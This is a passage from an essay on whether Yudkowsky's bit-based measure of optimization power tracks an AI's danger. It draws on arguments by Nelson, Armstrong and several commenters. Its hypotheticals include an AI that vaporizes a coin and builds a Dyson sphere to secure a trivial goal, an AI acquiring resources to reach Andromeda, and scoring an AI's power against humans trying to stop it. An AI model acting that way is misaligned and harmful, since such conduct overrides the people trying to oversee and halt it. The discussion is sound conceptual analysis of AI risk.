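In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky wrote that the notion of a "powerful optimization process" is necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He argued that if an AI wipes out everyone, it doesn't matter whether people considered it "really intelligent". But an AI with only a very weak ability to steer the future toward what it prefers couldn't do much harm or good.

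A system with a low score can still be dangerous. Nelson imagined an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin will not land heads the next time someone flips it. To make sure, the AI vaporizes the coin. It then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects the energy of a star, to power an endless search for signs that the coin survived. Its score is still slightly less than 1 bit. Even without the AI, the chance of the coin not landing heads was slightly more than half, since it could have landed tails, landed on its edge or never been flipped.

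Yudkowsky's statement about weak optimizers is about ability, and this AI has enormous ability. The score doesn't reflect that ability because the goal is so easy to achieve, but other measures do. The plan-space measure gives the AI 39.9 bits if only one plan in a trillion makes heads as unlikely as the AI's plan does. Relative entropy is also high, because it includes every change to the world, whether or not the AI cares about it. If a Dyson sphere had a one in 10³⁰ chance of appearing without the AI, and the AI was certain to build one, the relative entropy is at least 99.7 bits.

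A system can also score low because its goal is too hard. Armstrong compared a system whose goal is to compose a brilliant sonnet with an identical system whose goal is to compose one while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. The first has more optimization power, but the second is plausibly more dangerous, since it has a reason to acquire a lot of energy and material for the journey. One commenter was confused, because a sonnet in Andromeda is a smaller target and should be worth more bits. It would be worth more if the system reached Andromeda, but until then the score reflects only how far the system has got, even though it could do a lot of damage along the way.

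The score ranks outcomes by the system's own preferences, so it doesn't measure harm, which depends on the preferences of everyone else. An asteroid has no preferences, so it scores 0 bits even if it destroys a city.

### High scores and small gains

A high score doesn't show that a system is dangerous either. A program that prints ten million 0s scores 9,999,999 bits on Ord's task and is harmless. Even on a task people care about, a very rare result may be hardly any better than an ordinary one. Armstrong wrote that we need not fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human solution but only slightly better.

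Two replies defended the measure. One commenter called this a feature, because it shows that the universe doesn't allow much optimization in that direction. Another gave an example in which every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is then enough to get 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The commenter saw nothing wrong with the AI in such a case, because nearly perfect solutions to the problem are common.

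Both replies are fair, but the number of bits still doesn't measure how much was gained. Measuring that requires utilities, as in the variants that count how much better an outcome is. A gain of 0.01 might also matter a great deal. If the values are the chances that a vaccine will stop a pandemic, people would have good reason to want the extra hundred bits.

### Scoring against opposition

To measure something closer to danger, Armstrong asked what a system would score if humans were trying to stop it. This "opposed" score works well for simple programs. In his exchange with Tyler, he said that a simple algorithm may have immense optimization power when left alone, but almost none if competent agents try to frustrate it. For instance, the program that finds zero is no threat to anyone who can switch off the computer.

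He saw that the idea has a serious limit, because a very powerful system with a nearly unattainable goal would still score low under opposition. He suggested that the difference between the opposed and ordinary scores might be a better measure of power. If opposition lowers a system's score from 20 bits to 18, its opponents can apparently do little about it, whereas a fall from 20 bits to 1 means they can nearly always stop it. But the difference is zero for a system that scores 0.1 bits with or without opposition, and that system might be helpless or might be the one trying to reach Andromeda.

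The opposed score also depends on whether the opponents are part of the baseline. Suppose some people want Nelson's coin to land heads and, without the AI, would fail only one time in a million. If the reference distribution includes their efforts, the AI scores 19.9 bits for stopping them. If the reference is still an ordinary coin flip, the AI scores just under 1 bit, however hard they try. Including the opponents therefore reveals much more of the AI's power, but it requires predicting what they would achieve without the AI.

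Another commenter imagined putting several optimizers in a room and seeing which is left at the end, or whose goal the room ends up satisfying. As the commenter noted, this works as a ranking only if a much stronger optimizer nearly always beats a weaker one, and it may be of little use when a system has no rivals. It would also be a reckless way to test a system that might be dangerous.

### What the number can still answer

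The number of bits is not suited to ranking minds or measuring danger, but it has narrower uses. It gives the chance that a stated baseline would have done at least as well. If two programs pursue the same goal on the same machine for the same length of time, it shows which got further and how much rarer its result was. It also shows how much a method gains over blind guessing. The best of 51,000 random points scores about 16.5 bits on average, while the program that moves toward zero one step at a time scores 1,000 bits with about the same number of checks.
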